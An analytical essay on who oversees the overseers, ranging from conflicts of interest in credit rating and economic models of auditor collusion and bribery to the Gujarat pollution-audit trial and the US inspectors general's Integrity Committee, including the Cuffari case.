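In April 2009 the SEC held a meeting at which participants proposed new ways to pay the agencies. The most obvious is to charge investors, but investors do not always want accurate ratings. A fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds can earn more if a risky bond gets a good grade, and an investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. The SEC's rules therefore also treat payment by subscribers as a conflict of interest. Charging investors is also difficult in practice because anyone can use a rating once it is public, so most investors will wait for someone else to buy it. Keeping ratings private would solve this but leave small investors without them.

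Another option is to have issuers keep paying for ratings but not let them choose the agency. In 2010 the Senate approved Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign an agency to each new structured security. Issuers would have had no more say over their examiner than audit firms have over PCAOB inspectors. They could no longer have shopped for the first rating, and agencies would have had much less to gain from leniency. Opponents could fairly say that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as an official one. In the final Act, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not set up the board.

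Congress also tried to reduce the demand for ratings by telling federal agencies to remove them from their rules. If investors don't have to buy AAA securities, rating agencies gain less from inflating ratings. But many private contracts still refer to ratings, and so do state capital rules for insurers.

The insurers' rules are one reason people now worry about private credit, which is loans that companies get directly from investment funds and other lenders instead of selling bonds to the public. Insurers hold many of these loans, and agencies often share the ratings only with the parties to the deal. The borrower wants a high grade because it lowers the interest rate, the fund because it makes the loan easier to sell, and the insurer because it can then hold less capital. All three had close counterparts in the mortgage market, but outsiders there could at least see the ratings and question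 the agencies about them.

A loan to one company does not depend on correlation the way a CDO tranche does, so misrating the loan should do less damage. This advantage shrinks when funds pool the loans and sell senior claims on the pool. Insurance regulators could test for inflated ratings by having their own analysts re-rate a random sample of the loans without seeing the original ratings. They would not have to wait for a recession to cause defaults.

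## Why supervisors collude with those they supervise

Analysts at the rating agencies could approve a weak mortgage deal without hiding anything. Economists who study collusion usually start with a more deliberate failure, in which a supervisor finds evidence of a problem and agrees to hide it. Jean Tirole published the standard model of this kind of collusion in 1986.

In the model, a principal, such as a company's owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose work she cannot judge herself. She therefore also hires a supervisor, such as an auditor, who sometimes finds evidence that would cost the manager money. The auditor cannot forge evidence, but he can hide it. The owner can't tell an auditor who hid evidence from one who found none, because both submit the same report, so the manager has a reason to pay the auditor to hide what he finds.

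Such payments are usually worth less to the auditor than they cost the manager, who may have to pay in favors instead of money or spend money to keep the payment secret. Tirole assumed such losses in a 1992 version of the model. In the 1986 version, the supervisor dislikes risk, and *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that this dislike can account for the losses.

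### The price of an honest report

Suppose a manager gains 100 by hiding evidence, and a bribe to the auditor loses 40% of its value in transfer. The manager will pay up to 100, of which 60 reaches the auditor. If the owner offers the auditor a reward *R* for producing the evidence, *R* must be at least 60 for reporting to be worth as much as the largest bribe. In general, if the manager gains *S* from concealment and a share *k* of any bribe reaches the auditor, the reward must satisfy *R* ≥ *kS* to keep the auditor honest.

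The owner gains from this only because bribes lose value in transfer. If the manager's 100 comes at her expense, she pays the auditor 60 to recover 100. If bribes lost nothing, she would have to pay him the whole 100 and would gain nothing by hiring him. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this arrangement a "bounty-hunter" scheme.

Punishing the manager more severely can make it harder to keep the auditor honest. If exposure would cost the manager 150, he will offer the auditor up to 150 to stay silent, and the auditor's reward for reporting him has to rise to 90. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) concludes for this reason that the owner should not aim for maximum deterrence.

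The manager can also pay the auditor to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. It is harder to expose than concealment because the auditor has no hidden evidence for anyone to find. Someone would have to repeat his search to catch him, as researchers later arranged for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

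### The inspector's price

The owner can threaten the auditor with a fine as well as offering him a reward. She appoints an inspector, a second-tier overseer who catches concealment with probability *q*, and the auditor then pays a fine *F*. If he reports the evidence, he gets *R*. If he hides it, he gets 60 from the manager and loses *qF* on average. He is therefore honest if

*R* + *qF* ≥ 60.

With a fine of 200 and a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine *qF* is 60, so the owner needs to offer only a token reward to break the tie. This assumes the manager keeps his 100 even after the inspector exposes the concealment. If he would lose it, hiding the evidence is worth only 70 to him on average. Of that, 42 would reach the auditor, so a fine of 140 would be enough.

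But the inspector can take bribes too. Once she has found the concealment, the auditor will pay up to 200 to avoid the fine. After the 40% loss, 120 reaches her, so her silence can earn her twice as much as the auditor's earned him. If the owner relies on fines and a 30% chance of detection at every tier, the amounts keep doubling:

| Overseer | Most that a bribe can deliver | Fine needed to deter it |
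|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 60 | 200 |
| Inspector | 120 | 400 |
| Inspector's overseer | 240 | 800 |
| Next overseer up | 480 | 1,600 |

By the tenth tier the fine would be 102,400. Each fine is *k*/*q* times the one below it, so the fines grow whenever the chance of detection is smaller than the share of a bribe that reaches the recipient. If each overseer caught 80% of concealments, the first fine would be 75 and each later fine would be a quarter smaller than the one before. The person at the top of such a chain would only have to resist a small bribe. But catching 80% of concealments would probably mean redoing most of the work of the tier below, and PCAOB inspectors read only a small share of a large firm's audits.

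A corrupt inspector can still deter the auditor if she demands a large enough bribe, so the owner is better off with a greedy one. If she demands the full 200 that the auditor would have been fined, he has the same reason to be honest as before. If he can bargain her down to 20, his expected loss from hiding the evidence falls from 60 to 6, and he will take the manager's bribe.

The owner could also give the inspector 120 of the auditor's fine as a reward for exposing the auditor. This would end the regress if inspectors could never invent evidence and auditors could always pay the fine, but neither assumption is very safe.

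### Outside auditors and pairs of auditors

In their 1993 paper, Kofman and Lawarree end the regress of overseers by assuming that outside auditors never collude with the manager. Inside auditors may collude, but they are free, while outside auditors cost money. The owner's best plan may therefore be to rely on the inside auditor and send an outside one at random.

Suppose an outside audit costs 50 and always uncovers concealment. If the owner orders one 30% of the time when the inside auditor reports nothing, she spends an average of 15 per empty report. Rewarding the auditor for reporting evidence instead costs her 60 each time he finds some. Random audits are therefore cheaper than rewards if he finds evidence more than a fifth of the time.

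The 1996 paper acknowledges that the outside auditor's honesty was an assumption. That assumption is plausible for an auditor who has never met the manager and does not expect to return, but much less so for an accounting firm that audits the same company every year and wants to keep the contract.

In 1996, Kofman and Lawarree therefore dropped the assumption and let every auditor take bribes. In their model, the owner sends two auditors at once and asks each for a report. If the reports disagree, she rewards the auditor with evidence and punishes the other. The manager now has to bribe both, so in the running example he can offer each 50, of which each receives 30. A reward of 31 and a punishment worth 31 are enough to keep both honest. An auditor who expects his colleague to lie earns 31 by exposing him and 30 by joining in. If he expects his colleague to tell the truth, lying brings a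 bribe of 30 but a punishment of 31. The owner never pays the reward, because honest auditors don't disagree.

This arrangement ends the regress by having two guards watch each other as adversaries. Kofman and Lawarree say that the two must not be able to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely when they deal with each other repeatedly. A government that draws auditors from a large pool can perhaps meet these conditions, but the Big Five accounting firms could not, because they reviewed one another for years.

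Sending two auditors every time is also expensive, so the owner might send the second only sometimes. If neither auditor knows whether he is first or second, a large punishment can keep both honest as long as each expects the other to be honest. But if each expects the other to take bribes, no punishment works, because nobody will expose anyone. Suppose that auditors receive the full value of any bribe, the owner sends a second auditor 30% of the time, and the reward is 100. An auditor who thinks everyone else is corrupt will settle for a bribe of about 23, and the manager can afford about 77.

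Hurwicz allowed for the same difficulty when he defined successful enforcement. He thought it too strict to require that obeying the law be each person's best choice whatever others do, because someone who normally obeys the law may be worse off for obeying it when everyone else is breaking it.

Kofman and Lawarree propose secretly telling some second auditors that they are second. The owner sends a second auditor only when the first has reported nothing, so a second auditor who knows he is second and finds evidence also knows that the first auditor hid it, and he can collect the reward. The manager would have to match the reward to silence him, but doesn't know which auditors the owner has told. If the owner tells half of the second auditors, a reward of 90 and a punishment worth 480 are enough in this example to make bribery unprofitable.

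The scheme works only if the owner keeps her secret and nobody sells it. Kofman and Lawarree suggest it for the U.S. tax service, where the law keeps tax returns inside the Treasury and makes outside audits nearly impossible. It would have been less useful at the PCAOB in 2016, when an employee was passing inspection lists to KPMG.

### Chains in which everyone takes bribes

Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra studied a related regress of monitors for monitors in 1992. Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) proves a discouraging theorem about one version of it. Each monitor can investigate the one below at some cost, or accuse him without investigating. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can take a bribe from the culprit to stay silent. The model assumes that nobody has a conscience and that investigations sometimes miss guilt.

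A numerical example shows why the chain fails. Suppose the auditor faces a fine of 200. He would pay a bribe of up to 200 to avoid it, and bribes in this model lose nothing in transfer, so the inspector needs a reward of at least 200 to expose him. But a reward that large tempts her to accuse him without investigating. If the monitor above her would catch a baseless accusation 80% of the time, only a fine of at least 250 would deter her. The monitor then needs a reward of 250 to refuse her bribe and, if his own baseless accusations would also be caught 80% of the time, a fine of about 313 to deter him from making them.

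Rewards therefore have to grow without limit, or monitors at some tier will not investigate honestly. The monitors just below them can then make accusations blindly without fear, and honesty breaks down at every tier below. A real chain has a last member whom nobody checks, so the breakdown can begin there. By the theorem, even an endless chain would fail if rewards were limited.

In this model, the regress ends only if society has unlimited money for rewards or some monitors are ethical. Strulovici takes this as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethics. That reading may be a little too strong, because his proof works only if bribes lose almost none of their value when they are paid. If they lost 40%, it would no longer follow that rewards have to grow.

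Hurwicz called ethical monitors "intervenors". They are common enough that most courts and inspectorates function. If bribes get larger at each tier, as in the table, ethical monitors would be more useful at the bottom of the chain than at the top. An honest auditor has to turn down a bribe of 60, while an honest person two tiers higher has to turn down 240. But there are fewer posts to fill at the top, and voters or legislators may examine the candidates more closely.

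Hurwicz's other ways to end the regress rely on self-interest. In his account of officials who arrested a ring of bribe-takers, the officials must have valued promotion above any share of the bribes. This is plausible when the public cares about the crime, as with bribery, because arrests make the news and help careers. But few people win promotion by revealing that an inspector read too few files. Hurwicz also accepted that some rules cannot be enforced in some societies, and gave Prohibition as a possible example.

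Strulovici doubts that the circle of guards would work, because each guard has some indirect control over the one watching him.

### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Honest monitors can also be lazy. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes a monitor do the work without anyone above him repeating it. A 2010 draft uses a restaurant as an example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night, but if she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count the money.

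Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

Rahman works out the payments for a similar case, in which the owner sometimes secretly asks a worker to shirk. In the restaurant, suppose counting takes effort that Bob values at $1, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays him $10 for catching a planted shortage and about $1.11 for a correct all-clear. If he counts, he earns an average of $2 a night, or $1 after subtracting his effort. He would also average $1 by always guessing "mismatch" or always guessing "no mismatch", so slightly higher payments make counting the better choice. The payment for catching a shortage has to be larger when tests are rarer. If Ann takes money only one night in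 a hundred, it has to be $100.

Tests like this are common. The U.S. Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens. Police investigators in Oakland and New York dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the work.

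Rahman also answers the worry that a monitor might find a shortcut that no test can detect. A shortcut that produces the same reports as proper checking, whatever the workers do, catches misconduct just as well, so there is no need to prevent the shortcut. The monitor might then find a shortcut from that shortcut, but with finitely many options the series has to stop.

Planted violations end the regress of overseers checking overseers because the person who plants them already knows the right answer. The method plausibly works for weapons in suitcases and money in tills, but it is much harder to apply to judgments whose right answer nobody knows yet, such as whether house prices will drop and cause a AAA security to fail. A test also covers only the kinds of violation that the tester has thought of.

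The tester also needs a reason to run the tests honestly. Ann has one because the money is hers. In a government agency, the tester is another employee, who might warn a favored inspector. Strulovici objects that Rahman's contract is open to corruption between the principal and the person being monitored. Rahman acknowledges that the contract fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner asked him to do.

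The restaurant version has a more basic problem with collusion. Suppose a cashier steals $50 on a night when Ann took nothing. Bob finds the shortage and would normally report it, because most shortages are Ann's tests. But if the cashier shows him the stolen money, Bob knows this one is real. Under Ann's contract, he earns nothing by reporting it and $1.11 by keeping quiet, even without a bribe. Planted violations are therefore a good remedy for monitors who don't look, but Ann needs to separately reward reports of real thefts if she also wants Bob to tell her what he finds.

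### Influence without a bribe

The hope of a job can have the same effect as a bribe, and it may be cheaper for the firm. In the running example, the manager spends 100 to give the auditor 60, but a firm that hires a skilled inspector gets useful work for the salary. Nobody has to promise anything, so a second-tier overseer may have no agreement to discover. Career hopes can also make inspectors stricter, if their likely employers value a reputation for finding faults. The temptation to be lenient is greatest when the best jobs for former inspectors are at the firms they inspect, as in auditing.

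Threats can also silence a supervisor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a monitor who knows about misconduct and fears retaliation for reporting it. The manager doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, and the threat increases the reward the auditor needs in order to report. If the manager can credibly threaten harm worth 80 and also offers a bribe worth 60 to the auditor, the auditor needs to expect at least 140 from reporting. Raising rewards is expensive, and it is often better to make it hard for the manager to work out who reported him.

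Capture through a shared outlook is hard to correct with rewards or fines. An auditor who agrees with managers that a missing test is unimportant does not expect a fine for leaving it out of his report, because he doesn't think he is hiding anything. An inspector from the same profession may well agree with him. An outsider is more likely to notice the omission, but may also mistake a sensible judgment for a lenient one.

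The models also assume that the supervisor can obtain evidence without the agent's help. In practice, the agent often supplies it, as PwC did with most of its known breaches of the independence rules. Even an incorruptible inspector might therefore overlook small breaches so that the firm keeps disclosing large ones. From the outside this looks much like collusion, since the inspector stays quiet in return for information, but the public may benefit from that information. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether inspectors ever use the information against the firms that disclosed it.

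## An experiment in re-checking auditors in Gujarat

Four economists tried several of these remedies on working auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. Until then, the plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors.

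In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a charity that helped fund the experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered yearly audits of highly polluting plants, on top of inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the board.

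The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have been taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely read them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board was not following them up, but the court refused.

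### What the trial changed

The researchers worked with the board in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received their pay from a central pool instead of from the plant.
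- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the bottom quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

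Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might repeat their work. These visits showed how truthful ordinary audits were.

### Readings just below the limit

The table compares the auditors' readings with the back-checks for eight pollutants. The percentages come from the study's regression estimates.

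| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 37% | 18% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 10% | 9% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checkers found it. The new rules cut this gap to about 5 points.

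"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in boiler smoke. Ordinary auditors reported 73% of plants in this range, but the back-checkers found only 19% there and 59% over the limit.

The back-checkers' readings spread widely on both sides of the limit, which suggests that the cluster the auditors reported just below it was not real. A cluster alone would not prove fraud, since plants might spend just enough on filters to get under the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants already narrowly met it, but either would have produced the same cluster in the back-checks. Some plants were even much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which is hard to explain as a favor to the plant. Auditors probably wrote down passing numbers without measuring because it saved money. A number just under the limit was also less likely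 to attract attention than a very low one.

A regulator could look for such clusters in the reports it already has, at almost no cost. However, auditors who knew about the test could evade it by inventing more varied numbers. They would find it much harder to match a measurement that nobody has taken yet.

Advance notice seems to explain only a small part of the gap between auditors' and back-checkers' readings. Auditors arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and neglect them afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then get a lower reading than an unannounced back-checker. But plants under the new rules also knew when the auditor was coming, and the gap nearly disappeared at those plants.

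Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones either. Strulovici took his model to show how much oversight depends on ethical monitors, but in Gujarat a given firm's honesty depended heavily on who was paying it and whether anyone would repeat its work.

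### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollution. The study's evidence is much stronger for water, where pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, than for air, where the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

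A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also affect the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11. They had good reason to think these readings were genuine, because the plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. Still, the evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful.

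The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up, and many of them stayed over the limit. Plants had little reason to prevent small violations, because a truthful report of one carried little risk of a severe penalty. When a plant was over the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or power cuts. When a plant was at more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. More accurate auditors could not have changed plants' incentives to prevent small violations without a stricter regulator.

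They also could do little about plants that avoided audits. About 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed that the rules did not cover them. The penalty for skipping an audit was supposed to be closure, but the researchers suspect that some of the dirtiest plants took the risk.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

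### Which change did the work

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Testing every combination would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few plants per group for a clear answer.

The changes probably needed one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, even with back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an auditor chosen at random would still have to cut corners. A higher fee alone would have achieved little. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more per audit than plants usually paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the 21,000 and gone on inventing numbers.

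Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, a year before their pay depended on accuracy. The researchers had not yet announced any penalty for inaccurate readings. Auditors may have feared being dropped from the scheme, or they may have been more honest because they no longer had to please the plant.

When one group of auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, the readings they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group's. This suggests that the bonus helped, assuming nothing else changed then for only one group.

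The uncertainty matters because some of the changes are harder to maintain than others. A regulator can assign auditors with a computer program, but back-checks require skilled people to visit plants every year.

### Who would check the back-checkers

The trial treated the colleges' readings as correct, which was reasonable for two years. The researchers hired the colleges, and the colleges never audited the kind of plant in the trial. Auditors also started reporting more violations, which they would have had no need to do if they had been bribing the colleges to confirm false passes.

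A permanent system would put more pressure on the back-checkers. An auditor with 15 plants could earn 262,500 rupees a year more in the top pay band than in the bottom one, and might share some of that with a friendly back-checker. Auditors and colleges would also get to know each other over the years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the results might weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. The colleges also audited Gujarat's most polluting plants, which paid them directly.

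A regulator could reduce this risk by sending two colleges to some of the same plants without telling either about the other. It could also send their laboratories water samples whose contents it already knew, which would test the colleges without adding another tier of fallible checkers. But prepared samples would not reveal that a back-checker had taken his sample from the wrong pipe.

Pollution changes from day to day, so even when a back-check is honest, one mismatch is poor evidence that an auditor lied. (Duflo and colleagues point out that this variation also means the regulator doesn't have to plant violations the way Rahman's restaurant owner did.) A pattern of low readings across many plants is much better evidence, so the bonus formula averaged the differences over nine measurements. But it let errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who understated one pollutant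 and overstated another could have scored well. If auditors had learned to exploit this, the regulator would have needed a different formula.

### Judgments that nobody can remeasure

Back-checks work well for smoke measurements because two competent people with the same instrument should get similar numbers. A back-check is less useful for a forecast, such as whether a company will survive the year, because if two accountants disagree, nobody yet knows which of them is right.

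A second accountant with no tie to the company may still find that the first was careless or lenient, as the Department of Labor did when it re-evaluated pension audits. But repeating a judgment does little to catch a mistake that both people would make, such as assuming in 2006 that house prices would keep rising.

Paying for agreement is also riskier for judgments than for measurements. In Gujarat, an auditor's surest way to match the college's reading was to measure the pollution. An accountant paid to match a second accountant could guess what the second would say. If he noticed something unusual that most accountants would miss, he would lose money by reporting it.

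But many judgments depend on facts that someone can recheck. The rating agencies never verified the loan data behind mortgage securities. Back-checks on a sample of borrowers' incomes could have exposed false information without anyone forecasting house prices.

Random assignment may need adjusting too. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors could be assigned to a client for more than a year, because they need time to learn its books.

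### What the regulator did next

In 2012, the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checking by academics. The changes needed the High Court's permission, and random assignment and fixed fees took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

J-PAL said in its press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the reports themselves, and nobody was repeating the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

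The board was short of staff. In 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, published a review of air pollution control in Gujarat. The review's chapter *Other important issues* says the state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the board's workload had grown several times over. More government inspections would not have been an efficient substitute for better audits. The economists' grant report, reproduced on Grantome, says inspectors had to visit and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

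CAG also examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019, after the reform. Some air readings in the reports did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The chapter gives neither the size nor the direction of the mismatches, so they do not prove that auditors were still understating pollution. Back-checks would have helped to show whether they were. The reports were also not public, so residents near a plant could not question them.

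Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but had not adopted one by 2019, partly because they had no system of private auditors to reform.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also let auditors take on work assigned by a project's owner. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance. If regulators came to rely on those audits, the old conflict of interest would return. The rules assign an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements. When an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final.

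The blogger gulzar05 (2015) credited the trial with helping to overcome resistance inside the regulator, but doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than ones chosen and paid by the firms they audit. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size was not, nor was how differently the same audit firms would behave under the two sets of rules.

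Members of the team later tested other ways of controlling pollution, according to J-PAL. In Surat, they randomly assigned some factories with continuous emissions monitors to a market for pollution permits, and those factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. In the state of Maharashtra, they studied public star ratings for large plants, based on government tests. Neither project repeated the comparison between auditors whose work was re-checked and auditors whose work was not, so neither can show whether Gujarat lost much by leaving out the back-checks.

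## Inspectors general and the committee that investigates them

Gujarat's reform worked partly by cutting the ties between auditors and the plants they checked, but U.S. federal inspectors general cannot cut such ties because they work inside the agencies they inspect.

Congress created the position in the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal. Each inspector general runs an independent office that audits an agency's programs and investigates fraud and misconduct. In the six months to September 2025, the HUD Office of Inspector General, which covers the housing department, received 12,724 complaints through its hotline, questioned $219.4 million of spending, and reported 33 convictions.

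An inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress, which gets a report from each office twice a year. The agency head supervises the inspector general but generally may not stop an audit or an investigation. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, notes in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) that a federal court called this supervision "nominal". Inspectors general can only recommend changes, but agency heads have a reason to act because Congress may read the same findings.

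The President nominates the inspectors general of the departments and other large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. At smaller agencies, the head of the agency appoints the inspector general.

The inspectors general all belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress established in 2008. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Council develops standards for their work and helps build a trained workforce. The members elect a chair, but the "executive chair" is an official of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Each member office pays the Council a share of its budget. Accounting firms also funded the Public Oversight Board that oversaw them, but inspectors general, unlike those firms, have no profits to protect.

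### Two checks on inspectors general

The first check is peer review. Federal auditing standards require an outside review of each audit office at least once every three years, and inspector general offices take turns reviewing one another. Reviewers give the same three grades that accountants now use. In a separate review of investigations, they check whether an office's policies and procedures meet the Council's standards.

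Reviewers rotate, so an office cannot choose a lenient one, whereas an accounting firm could. But the reviewers are not the office's competitors, and among accounting firms, competitors were stricter reviewers than non-competitors.

Peer review examines how an office works in general, so it is poorly suited to an accusation against the person in charge. Such accusations go to the Council's Integrity Committee, which consists of several inspectors general and one representative each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. The committee can investigate inspectors general and their senior staff for abuse of authority, gross waste, serious rule violations, and conduct that undermines an inspector general's independence or integrity, but it does not handle crimes.

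GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) describes how the Committee handles a complaint. One employee, the program manager, decides whether it warrants a case number. A small group then checks whether another agency should take it, since the Justice Department handles criminal allegations and the Office of Special Counsel generally handles prohibited personnel practices. The Committee discusses the case at its next meeting and can close it, ask the accused for a response, or refer it to its chair for investigation.

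The Committee's own staff are the program manager and a few lawyers, so the chair borrows investigators from another inspector general's office and reimburses that office. The investigators write a report, and the accused has ten days to respond. The Committee then decides whether the evidence proves the allegations and sends its conclusions to whoever has the power to appoint the accused, the only person who can act on them. For most senior inspectors general this is the President, but at the smaller agencies it is the head of the agency that the accused inspects.

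### Sixteen thousand complaints

Between October 2020 and March 2025, the Committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. That is about 3,600 complaints, 100 cases and three investigations a year.

A public website probably attracts many complaints about people or problems that the Committee has no power to investigate, so these numbers are not evidence that it protects fellow inspectors general. The greater worry is that a single employee decided which complaints to set aside. The Committee's standards require a lawyer to review any complaint that the program manager considers frivolous. But the Committee's lawyer told GAO that the chair had ended this review in January 2021, and nobody changed the written rule.

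GAO drew its random sample from the opened cases, so its study cannot show how many good complaints were among the other 15,785. Checking would take little work. If an independent reviewer reread 300 of them, chosen at random, and found none worth opening, we could be 95% confident that the share worth opening was below 1%. Even 1% would be about 158 complaints, roughly ten times the number of investigations the Committee completed.

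The investigations were slow. The law gives the chair 150 days to finish an investigation, after which he must brief Congress every month. The five investigations that GAO examined in detail took between 427 and 1,246 days. Committee officials told GAO that they had trouble finding offices that would lend staff and make the work a priority. An office that lends investigators is reimbursed but loses them for a year or more.

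The Committee also knew little about what the borrowed investigators were doing. They failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly updates they owed. The Committee relied on peer review to ensure the quality of their work. It expected each lending office to include these investigations among those a peer reviewer could choose, and to notify the Committee if a reviewer chose one. The Committee had never received such a notice and had no process for reading the offices' peer reviews, so it did not know whether reviewers had examined any of these investigations.

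In four of the five investigations, the Committee's final report differed from the investigators' report. In two, the Committee cleared someone of an allegation that the investigators thought they had proved. In a third, it treated a partly proven allegation as fully proven. In the fourth, it left out three allegations that the investigators had rejected. These differences are weak evidence that the Committee favors colleagues, because GAO chose the five cases by judgment rather than at random, and the Committee was sometimes more lenient than the investigators and sometimes harsher.

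Outsiders can at least see these disagreements, because the Committee attaches the investigators' report to its own. The PCAOB publishes nothing comparable about findings it removes from a draft. But the Committee recently decided to tell investigators to stop saying whether they consider an allegation proved. That will prevent contradictions between the two reports, but also make it harder to notice if the Committee has been lenient.

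The Council agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the second review of frivolous complaints and explaining disagreements with investigators.

GAO has an inspector general too, whose staff closed 17 investigations in six months of 2025, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). GAO audits the Committee, the Committee can investigate GAO's inspector general, and the inspector general investigates GAO, forming a circle much like Hurwicz's guards. GAO sensibly left cases about its own inspector general out of its study to protect its independence, but as a result the study did not examine how the Committee handles those cases.

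### Joseph Cuffari

The Committee's findings against Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, show how little it can do once it finds misconduct. President Trump nominated Cuffari, and the Senate confirmed him in 2019.

Cuffari fell out with some of his senior staff almost at once. According to The Daily Signal's *Is This Unelected Panel Targeting Trump-Appointed Inspectors General?*, his office referred allegations against three of them to the Integrity Committee in October and November 2019. One allegation was that employees had used office resources to try to block his Senate confirmation. In a later lawsuit, he said he had faced "apparent insubordination".

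The Committee eventually investigated Cuffari himself, and on October 2, 2024, it told President Biden that Cuffari had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct. POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* describes a $1.4 million investigation that Cuffari had ordered in retaliation against whistleblowers. The Committee also criticized him for giving evasive answers to the Committee and to Congress. It recommended "appropriate action, up to and including removal", according to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024).

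Cuffari has denied wrongdoing and said his actions against employees were justified. He also sued to stop the Committee in March 2023, but a judge dismissed the case. He and his allies sued again in June 2024, a few weeks after the Committee showed him a draft of its findings on retaliation. According to POGO's *A Watchdog’s War on Oversight*, they argued that the Committee's structure was unconstitutional, that it had not followed required procedures, and that its findings could damage the reputations of Cuffari and two aides.

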